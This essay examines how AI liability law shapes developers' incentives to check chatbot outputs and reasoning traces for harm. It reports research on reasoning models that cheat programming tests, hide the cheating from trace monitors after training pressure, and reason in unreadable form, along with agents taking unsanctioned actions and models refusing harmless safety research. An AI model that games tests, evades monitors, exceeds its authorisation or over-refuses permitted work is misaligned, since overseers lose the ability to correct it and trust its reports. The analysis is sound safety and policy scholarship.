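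Wagner says the incentive to stay ignorant is weaker when harm appears immediately or is distinctive of a particular product, because victims can then prove the cause more easily. A chatbot's answer about a fatal dose meets both conditions, since the transcript records what it said and when. The argument applies better to slow harms. If years of talking to a chatbot made lonely people lonelier, for example, no single conversation could prove it, and the developer's own long-term study might be the only good evidence. Developers therefore probably have a stronger incentive to avoid such studies than to avoid checking individual messages.

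### Meta's research on teenagers

In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) extends the criticism to companies that may be distorting what is known about the harm they cause. Former employees and state officials have accused Meta of both avoiding and distorting research.

Meta once gave its researchers considerable freedom to study how its products affected people. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked some of their findings about Instagram and teenagers, and Meta then tightened its control over research. In September 2025 former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that its lawyers had restricted research on children who used its virtual reality products. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues related to those products since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety.

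Court filings unsealed that November described a 2020 study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta ended the project because it disliked the result. Meta says it stopped because the study's method was flawed.

In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, decided in October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read four documents in which Meta's researchers discussed what lawyers had told them in 2022 and 2023. In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use those findings. Another described the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health, a subject over which Meta was already facing lawsuits.

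A company's conversations with its lawyers are normally confidential, but Judge Williams applied an exception for advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct, and ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She found only probable cause and did not decide whether Meta had followed the advice. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

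In January 2026 two California courts considered the same documents and found that the exception did not apply. One relied on the fact that versions of the research from before and after the advice still existed. The other held that lawyers may confidentially advise a company on how to direct its future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

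Both rulings appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief supporting Meta, *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram, LLC* (2026). The Chamber argues that lawyers routinely correct careless drafts, for example when an employee's speculation reads like the company's conclusion, and that companies will stop asking for advice if courts treat such corrections as misconduct. The argument is fair about wording but less persuasive about blocking a study. The District's highest court declined to intervene in July. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the court held only that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error", which does not mean it agreed with her.

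The California rulings could make willful blindness harder to prove, because a plaintiff there may never see a lawyer's memo recommending against a harm check. The plaintiff could still tell the jury that the company had no check.

### The social media trials of 2026

Meta's internal documents were central to the trials that followed. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent toward a young woman, K.G.M., who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. The jurors found by ten votes to two that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). K.G.M.'s lawyers said that evidence of what the companies knew swayed the jury. Meta replied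 that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and has appealed.

Some of this evidence came from documents about growth, which Meta would have had even if it had never studied harm. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes a Meta document on how to "win big with teens" by attracting them before they were teenagers. An internal memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although users had to be at least 13.

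The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites a 2023 finding by Meta as an example of what the litigation revealed, and this finding is much closer to a harm check. Meta found that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly two million minors in three months, and that 22% of those recommendations led to a request to follow the account. Meta could learn this only by examining what its own software had done. An AI developer that totaled its flags every quarter would produce similar statistics, and they would probably be more damaging than any single flag because executives would be expected to read them.

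In August, Meta agreed to settle claims by 51 states and territories without admitting wrongdoing. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if other large social media companies adopt comparable protections for young users, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). A court must approve the agreement. EPIC, a privacy group, says the states' claims relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications.

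The states were suing Meta mainly over privacy violations and over telling consumers that its products were safe. The research was damaging partly because it contradicted what Meta had said in public, so publishing it would have weakened the claim that Meta misled consumers. A manager could easily miss this and conclude that the research was a mistake. OpenAI has published this kind of research at least once. In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure gives plaintiffs good evidence that OpenAI knew about the problem in general, but they can hardly accuse it of hiding the figure.

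### Hospitals that disclosed their errors

Some organizations have found that investigating and disclosing harm costs them less. Hospitals traditionally told injured patients very little, on their lawyers' advice. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began investigating injuries, telling patients about errors, and offering compensation when care had been unreasonable. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared the years before and after the program was fully in place. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The hospitals also spent less on compensation and lawyers.

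Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan at the time, so the program can't explain the whole decline. A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals had a better design, because it compared them with similar hospitals that had no such program. Claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, and liability did not get worse at any of them. This result is more modest, but it still contradicts the prediction that candor leads to many more lawsuits.

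Disclosure without compensation may work less well. Many states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) found that these laws did not reduce malpractice risk, and that doctors who don't regularly perform surgery faced more lawsuits and larger payments after their states adopted them. This may be because an apology alerts some patients to an error they would not otherwise have discovered.

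Hospitals also have legal protection that AI developers lack, because nearly every state keeps some of their internal error reviews confidential. The Michigan program dealt with patients one at a time, after an injury, and offered them money. A developer could do the same for an injured user. But the hospitals' success depended on acting, so it is weak evidence about the legal risk of a flag that nobody acted on.

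### Nuclear power and aviation

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers would reduce their liability by documenting their safety work thoroughly. It cites research on nuclear power in which judges, attorneys and insurers agreed that good safety records can help an operator. This research reports informed opinion and doesn't measure what happened to operators that kept such records.

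They also cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Japanese law already made nuclear operators strictly liable for accidents, without any cap, so ignorance gave them no legal advantage. But operators had other reasons to avoid bad news, such as the cost of shutting down a reactor to strengthen it. Likewise, if a legal reform stopped penalizing harm checks, some AI developers might still be unwilling to run them.

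Aviation has gone furthest in protecting people who report danger. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly escaped, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It has received more than two million reports and removes the names of the people who file them. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

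Many airlines also run something much like a harm check, using software to scan recorded data from routine flights for events such as an approach that was too fast. Under a 2001 rule, the FAA does not use data from approved programs to punish airlines or pilots, except for crimes and deliberate acts. A joint government and industry safety team reported that the risk of dying on a U.S. commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, while these programs were spreading. New aircraft and better cockpit warnings also contributed, and nobody has isolated the effect of the monitoring.

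The FAA's promise does not bind injured passengers, and courts have disagreed about whether pilots' safety reports are protected from discovery. A federal judge gave the reports limited protection after a 1995 crash in Colombia, but another refused to after a 2006 crash in Kentucky. Airlines kept their reporting programs anyway, and they have a strong reason to, since a crash is public and leads to lawsuits whatever the records contain. A chatbot can contribute to a death without anyone outside the family knowing, so its developer has less reason to check for harm.

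A chatbot developer would also have more flags to review than an airline. An airline's safety staff can follow up on the serious events its software finds. But suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and a harm check flags one in 1,000. Reviewing those 100,000 flags at five minutes each would keep more than 1,000 people busy full time. The developer would have to let software respond to most of the flags, and a plaintiff could then obtain a record of a warning that no employee had time to read.

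## What harm checks prevent, and how developers could avoid their legal cost

A developer that doesn't want plaintiffs to obtain 100,000 unread warnings a day could stop checking for harm, delete the results, or change how its models reason. How much harm this would do depends on how much the checks prevent, which researchers have tried to measure.

### Does reasoning about harm make a model safer?

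When OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024, it gave two reasons to expect that reasoning about harm would make models safer. Earlier models had to answer at once, without working through borderline requests. They also had to infer the rules from labeled examples because they hadn't been trained on the text of the rules. The o1 model did better than its rivals on safety tests, but it also differed from them in many ways besides safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning about harm.

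An experiment in *ThinkSafe* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of written reasoning. The researchers trained small open models from the Qwen3 family on examples of refusals and harmless answers. In one version, they deleted the written reasoning from the refusals and kept it everywhere else. Models trained that way gave harmful responses more often. They also got worse at reasoning in general, and one model's average score on reasoning tests fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. Some of the loss in safety may therefore have come from this general decline.

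Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, reached a much less favorable conclusion. They gave four open models thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. A simple classifier predicted from each model's internal state, just before its visible reasoning began, whether the model would eventually refuse, with up to 88% accuracy. The researchers also cut reasoning traces off after the first fifth and had the model answer eight times from that point. The model was usually consistent across the eight answers in whether it refused.

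Turning on reasoning changed a model's usual decision for at most 30% of prompts. No model improved both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Three answered more of both, and the fourth refused more of both. Many reasoning traces switched between arguments for refusing and for complying, but at about three quarters of those switches the outcome was already almost certain.

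If this is also true of the largest models, the first chatbot's sentence about self-harm may have given the plaintiff evidence without protecting the user. A developer could then remove the reasoning with little loss of safety. But it would be risky to conclude this, because the four models were small and each prompt called for a single decision. An agent that works on a task for hours faces many choices that it can hardly have made by its first word.

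The evidence on the newest large models is mixed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, handles dangerous requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But OpenAI also found Astra "less likely to include incriminating information" in its reasoning, so a monitor that reads this reasoning would raise fewer flags even if Astra behaved no better. OpenAI's other tests do suggest that its behavior improved.

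Advanced models can also take harmful actions that nobody authorized. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test in July in which AI agents "took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. In October, it published a follow-up on why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on. AISI had also found in September that OpenAI's Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's own result was more favorable.

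The worst case for a developer would be a model that wrote down the danger and went ahead anyway, because the injury would still happen and the record could be used as evidence against the developer. In that case, a separate program that could block the action would help more than further deliberation by the same model.

### What monitors catch by reading traces

Such a program can make good use of a trace that didn't affect the model's decision. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), tested this at OpenAI while training an advanced reasoning model to write software. The model earned rewards when its code passed automated tests, and it found two widespread ways to cheat. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the system skip the tests.

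The researchers used GPT-4o, a weaker model, as the monitor. It caught 60% of the cheating by these two methods when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the traces. The model often wrote its plan outright in the traces, in phrases such as "Let's hack". The experiment gives an unusually clear measure of what readable reasoning adds, though cheating on a programming test is very different from telling someone a fatal dose.

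Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite a more serious example. After a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its trace monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. This is the company's own judgment in hindsight, but a plaintiff would want such a statement because it identifies a precaution the company already had.

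### Dropping the check

Removing the check removes the developer's liability under a pure knowledge rule, but it makes the developer look careless under negligence. Even without the check, the conversations remain, and plaintiffs can ask for them. *The New York Times* and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles.

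A developer might instead keep its monitor but stop it from reading traces, which would leave fewer detailed explanations of danger in its files. At the rates Baker and colleagues measured, the monitor would then miss 40 of every 100 cheating attempts, up from five.

### Keeping the check but not its record

Software could also score each answer, block the dangerous ones, and immediately discard the score and the reasoning. Users would keep most of the protection, at least at first. But the developer couldn't see a pattern such as the alleged rise in Adam Raine's weekly flags. It would also have trouble measuring how often the check was wrong, and it would lose records that could help its defense.

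American law usually lets companies delete old data, and many do so to save money or protect privacy. But a company must preserve evidence once it is sued or should reasonably expect to be. Suppose the first company in the painkiller example deletes all traces after 24 hours, under a privacy policy it adopted long before the overdose. It probably faces no penalty for losing the trace if the user's lawyer first writes a month later, but it may face one if the lawyer writes the same afternoon and the company still lets the deletion go ahead that night.

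In federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies if a company loses evidence it should have kept because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence can't be replaced. A judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to the company, or enter judgment against it. State courts, where many injury suits begin, have their own rules. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

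During an antitrust case over its app store, Google continued to let employees' internal chats auto-delete after 24 hours. In 2023 the judge told jurors they could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case, and they found for its opponent, Epic Games. An AI developer that already faces dozens of suits over suicides and violence would find it similarly hard to argue that it didn't expect anyone to want its flags as evidence.

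On May 13, 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.* (Wang, 2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI argued that it had already kept billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing useful. Wang addressed this three days later in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.16.25 Order* (2025) and left her order in place. OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025), objecting that the order forced it to break its commitment to let users control their data. Stein ruled against the company in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve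 User Data* (2025), he thought it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The duty to keep new logs ended that September. Stein later upheld an order to produce 20 million chat logs, reasoning that the smaller sample and the removal of identifying details protected users' privacy (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). The law firm Duane Morris warns its clients about "expansive preservation demands" in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025).

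Wang's order applied to output logs from the day she issued it, but not to any that OpenAI had already deleted. A plaintiff who wanted reasoning traces would presumably have to ask for them specifically. A developer can therefore still reduce its legal exposure by deleting flags quickly, but only until someone sues, and the largest developers have already been sued over the most common kinds of harm.

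### Reasoning that nobody can read

If a model reasoned without words, its developer would have no written reasoning to delete. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one step of computation, so it solves a hard problem by writing down intermediate results and reading them back in. Researchers have built models that instead pass these results along as numbers, an unreadable form called "neuralese".

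In September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Astra's design moves in this direction. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Astra still produces a readable trace, and Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the reported design. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI's chief scientist promised to keep its models' reasoning interpretable.

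Monitoring models through their reasoning may get harder even if nobody wants unreadable models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better initial training and some design changes let models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning trace contains. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. Google DeepMind has also said its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, according to Davies and Bearman, although its traces remain legible.

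Unreadable reasoning would help a developer legally because a plaintiff who requested the trace would receive only numbers. The plaintiff would also struggle to prove willful blindness, because the developer could point to a good engineering reason for the design. Davies and Bearman expect that dropping written reasoning could make models considerably more efficient and capable.

Numbers can still be evidence, though. Ri and colleagues predicted refusals from a model's internal state, and a plaintiff's expert might train a similar classifier to look for signs that the model had recognized a danger. The expert would need access to the model itself, and a developer would fight much harder to withhold that than a page of text. The developer's own monitors would lose the information that raised detection from 60% to 95% in the coding experiment.

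### Training traces to look innocent

A developer could also keep readable traces but train its model to leave out anything embarrassing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that developers who showed users the full traces might feel pressure to make the reasoning "look safe" and avoid "prosaic legal and reputational risks", so they made no recommendation about showing traces to users.

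Korbak and colleagues describe this as a danger but do not name a developer that has done it. Outsiders would struggle to identify one, because a lawyer's advice is usually confidential and the same training can have other purposes. Baker and colleagues list several, including making traces that users can see comply with the company's content rules and shortening traces to reduce the cost of producing them.

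Traces are informative largely because developers haven't trained models to make their traces look good. A reasoning model's reward usually depends only on its final answer, so concealing a bad plan in the trace doesn't raise the reward. Baker and colleagues tested what happens when the reward also depends on the trace. They used a less advanced model that could edit the tests its code had to pass, although its instructions forbade this, and lowered its reward whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its trace.

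At first, this led the model to complete more tasks honestly. With further training, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. It still cheated less than a model trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating. In one example, the model discussed possible causes of a bug at length in its trace, then rewrote the test so that it couldn't fail. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against applying strong pressure of this kind to traces.

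Someone reading only the sanitized traces would conclude that the penalty had nearly eliminated cheating. A developer that sanitized its traces for legal reasons would mislead its own safety staff in the same way. Its records would also help its defense less, because a jury has no reason to be impressed by careful reasoning from a model trained to sound careful. A plaintiff who obtained the training instructions could present them as an attempt to hide evidence.

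Some of the damage is reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with a small model that earlier training had taught to evade a monitor. It cheated on 86.3% of programming problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of that cheating. The researchers then rewarded the model for writing traces that made its next output easier to predict, and penalized it for changing the output that followed a given trace. They did not use the monitor's verdicts, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to fool.

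Afterwards the model cheated on 26.6% of problems. The monitor caught only 37.4% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest solutions. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of all solutions to about 17%. If the method works on larger models, a plaintiff might cite it as a feasible way the developer could have kept its model's traces informative.

OpenAI suggests a simpler way to protect a developer's reputation. The developer leaves the raw trace unchanged, so monitors can still use it, and has a second model write a cleaned-up summary for users. This does little about lawsuits, because a plaintiff can ask for the original trace.

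### Refusing more often

When a check flags a dangerous answer, the developer's liability increases most if the model gives the answer anyway. The developer can avoid this by blocking every flagged answer. Of all the ways to reduce liability under a knowledge rule, this is the most likely to prevent injuries as well.

Most of the harm from excessive refusals falls on people other than the developer. Ri and colleagues tested several existing methods for making reasoning models safer and found that they mostly made the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Excessive refusals can also slow safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues), two Anthropic models frequently refused to help with such research when the institute tested them as coding assistants in an AI lab.

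A refusal also doesn't address what the developer has already learned. Even if ChatGPT had refused all of the shooter's requests, the Tumbler Ridge families could still complain that OpenAI didn't call the police. And a suicidal user who asks for a lethal dose and gets only a refusal may ask another chatbot, so it is better to withhold the dose and offer help.

### Relying on disclaimers

Disclaimers are the cheapest way for developers to limit their liability, and OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong helped it in *Walters*. A warning about accuracy is much less useful when the answer is correct and the danger is in what the user will do with it, as with the fatal dose in the painkiller example.

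American courts generally don't let the seller of a defective product use a disclaimer to escape liability for physical injuries. A user's agreement to the terms of service also can't take away the rights of a stranger whom that user attacks. A disclaimer stating clearly that nobody would act on reports might help against a claim that someone relied on the company's protection, as Doe says she did, but few companies would want to publish such a statement.

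A disclaimer doesn't keep the developer ignorant of the risk either. A notice telling users not to rely on a chatbot in a suicidal crisis is good evidence that the company expected some of them to rely on it.

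## AI liability laws and bills, sorted by the role of knowledge

A developer gains from dropping or hiding a harm check only where its knowledge matters legally. Legislators have begun to write liability rules specifically for AI. Under some of these laws and bills, liability depends on what the developer intended or knew. Under others, it depends on whether the product was safe, or on how a person would have behaved in the model's place. A separate group requires developers to report dangerous incidents to the government, usually after discovering them.

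### Intent in Texas, and knowledge of a user's age

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, covers only a few deliberate wrongs. For example, it prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" suicide, violence or crime. Neither company in the painkiller example would violate the act, because neither wanted its users to overdose.

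The act also protects companies that look for problems. A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through feedback, state guidelines or testing, including red-teaming. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* calls this a "self-discovery" exception. Read literally, the exception doesn't require the company to fix what it finds, although a court might not accept that reading.

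The protection has limited value. A company that set out to encourage suicide would already know this without red teaming, so the exception matters mainly when executives discover what one of their teams has done. It also applies only to suits by the state attorney general, who alone can enforce the act and must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation. A family suing for negligence could still use the test results. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can also demand a description of a system's monitoring and "any known limitations", and a company that has tested will have more limitations to list. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, expect the act to subject many businesses to regulatory review even though it bans little.

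Laws protecting children depend on knowledge more often. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 applies to a general-audience service only if the operator actually knows it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, has extra rules for any user the operator "knows" is a minor, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. An operator that estimates ages with software takes on these duties for each child it identifies, while one that accepts whatever birthday a user types can more easily say it didn't know.

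California has partly closed this gap with AB 1043, also enacted in 2025. From January 2027, operating system providers must ask for a user's age at device setup and pass an age range to apps. Once an app receives this signal, the law treats its developer as knowing the user's age range, whether or not the developer looks at the signal.

For suicide, however, SB 243 in effect requires a harm check. An operator may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, which a chatbot can't do without detecting those thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue. If the second company's chatbot counted as a companion, the company would be breaking the law before anyone took the painkillers.

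Illinois bill SB 3261, which Anthropic supported, would base liability on the injury to a child rather than on what the developer knew about the child. Developers would be liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress (Fortune, 2026).

### Reasonable care and defects in the AI LEAD Act

The main federal bill that would expand liability is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) lists the bill as being in the Senate Judiciary Committee.

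Under the bill, a plaintiff could win by proving that the developer "failed to exercise reasonable care" in designing the system and that this caused the harm. For a design defect, the plaintiff would normally have to identify a "reasonable alternative design", as many states already require, and adding a harm check could again count as one. The bill defines design to include "training, testing, auditing, and fine-tuning", so a plaintiff could also argue that failing to test the product was careless design. The definition also covers "unexpected skills or behaviors", which makes it harder for a developer to argue that a surprising answer was unrelated to its design.

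Under another provision, a jury could infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and nothing else fully explains it. This reduces the benefit of having no records, because a plaintiff might win without a flag or a trace as evidence.

Knowledge matters most in the claim for failure to warn. The plaintiff would have to prove that the developer "knew of" the risk or "reasonably should have foreseen" it, so ignorance would help the developer only if it was reasonable. The bill applies this test as of the time the product left the developer's control. That timing suits products that are shipped to buyers, but a chatbot running on its developer's own servers arguably never leaves the developer's control. If courts took that view, every flag raised during use could help prove what the developer knew.

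Developers would also face strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if they had "exercised all possible care". The bill leaves unclear how courts should identify such a defect, since its detailed test for defective designs refers back to the claim based on reasonable care. It also leaves unclear whether the "damages, restitution, or other compensation" that victims could recover would include punitive damages. If courts decided that it did, a flag that the developer ignored could still increase the award.

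The bill would stop developers from using their terms of service to limit liability unreasonably, which would make disclaimers less useful. It would also cover suits over injuries that predate it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Those suits might compensate some families, but they can't affect how developers built the products that hurt them. The bill would reward harm checks, especially those that block what they flag.

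### Rhode Island's comparison with a human

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would make developers of very large models strictly liable when a model injures someone other than its user through conduct that would be negligent, intentionally wrongful or criminal if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it. This liability would apply only if the user neither intended the conduct nor had reason to anticipate it. Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor of the legislation, told What's Up Newp (2025) that it concerns cases in which an AI system "does something harmful that the user never intended".

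Many wrongs require a state of mind, and the bill has an unusual way of applying that requirement to AI. Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to collect late rent, and the agent threatens to have a tenant beaten. A jury would probably conclude that a person who wrote that message meant to frighten the tenant, and the bill would have it presume the same about the agent. To rebut the presumption, the developer would have to persuade the jury that this particular system had not intended to frighten the tenant, presumably with evidence about how it worked. The developer could not rely on the argument that AI systems are "incapable of having mental states".

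At that point, a reasoning trace might show that the agent had misread a template, which would help the developer, or that it expected the tenant to be terrified, which would confirm the presumption. A developer with no trace would still face the presumption and have less evidence to rebut it. The bill therefore avoids most of the debate over whether a model's reasoning counts as its developer's knowledge, and developers would gain little by keeping no records. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary, objects that the presumption makes it much easier for plaintiffs to win, and that developers could be liable despite taking considerable care.

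Developers would have two defenses. One is that the model met the standard of care for people doing the same job. The other is "capabilities failure", where a model does its task badly but a person who made the same mistake would not be negligent. A company whose chatbot missed an hour of warning signs could not rely on this defense if a human adviser would have been negligent to miss them.

The Rhode Island Senate's version stalled in March 2025, when a committee held it for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). Representatives introduced a new version in February 2026, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), which covers models of any size and injuries to both users and non-users. The painkiller user would still have difficulty winning a claim, because the bill excludes conduct that the user intended, and this user asked for the dose.

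The 2026 version also makes both defenses absolute, so they would defeat ordinary negligence claims. That weakens the incentive to build better checks. Suppose an inexpensive classifier could detect dangers that even a competent person would miss. A developer whose model already behaved as well as a competent person would gain nothing in court by installing it. Under ordinary negligence law, a plaintiff could argue that the developer should have installed it.

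### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Other bills protect developers who publish information about their models. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025*, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from liability for errors that happen when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use AI to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a "model card" describing how it evaluated the system and what safeguards the system has, and a specification containing the main instructions that shape the system's behavior. Lummis denies that this is "blanket immunity" (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025).

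The immunity has two exceptions, and a developer that looks for problems could fall within either. The immunity would not cover recklessness, which a flag can help to prove. It would also lapse if the developer "discovers a new and material failure mode", doesn't update its documents within 30 days, and someone is hurt afterwards as a result. Suppose a chatbot for hospitals sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names. A developer that monitors the chatbot's answers will find the problem and have 30 days to disclose it, a deadline it would not face without monitoring.

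Still, the penalty for looking for errors is fairly mild. The developer that found the error could keep its immunity by publishing a warning, even if it took longer to fix the model. A developer also couldn't skip testing before release, because its model card must be at least as rigorous as those of its industry peers. The bill would reward that testing but make monitoring after release somewhat risky for a company that is slow to disclose what it finds.

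The RISE Act would discourage developers from training models to hide incriminating reasoning, because the published specification must include any constitution used in training and the instructions given to human raters. A developer that told its raters to penalize traces mentioning self-harm would have to publish that instruction or lose its immunity. The American Institute of Physics's tracker, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no action on the bill after its introduction in June 2025.

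Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a bill that OpenAI supported, would have given developers broader protection against liability for catastrophes. It covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage. Developers would not have been liable if they "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" the harm and had published a safety protocol and a report on the model.

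Illinois's *SB3444* (2026) would have removed liability for mere negligence in the worst cases. A developer that should have noticed a danger but didn't would have been immune, while one whose monitor flagged the danger might have had to defend itself against a claim of recklessness. The bill required a protocol describing how the developer would test for catastrophic risks and monitor the models it deployed. This would have stopped developers from openly refusing to look for dangers, but the bill left the quality of the testing largely to them. Experts told Fortune that the bill was unlikely to pass, and the Illinois General Assembly's official record shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22.

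California's SB 813 proposed protecting developers that complied with standards set by outside bodies. Its effect on harm checks would depend on those standards, since checking for harm would help a developer qualify for protection only if the standards required it.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly hurt someone. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but they may still present other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

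In California, neither company in the painkiller example could argue in its defense that its chatbot had decided on its own to give the dose. The first company could still argue that no employee knew about this user, because the law doesn't attribute a model's reasoning to its developer. The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition applies equally to developers whose models check for harm and those whose models don't, so its effect on harm checks is roughly neutral.

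### Duties to report what a developer finds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The law imposes no new liability for the harm itself. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, developers must report within 15 days "of discovering" the incident, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

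One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt. Developers would often need a monitor to notice such behavior, so a developer that stopped its monitors from reading traces would probably discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

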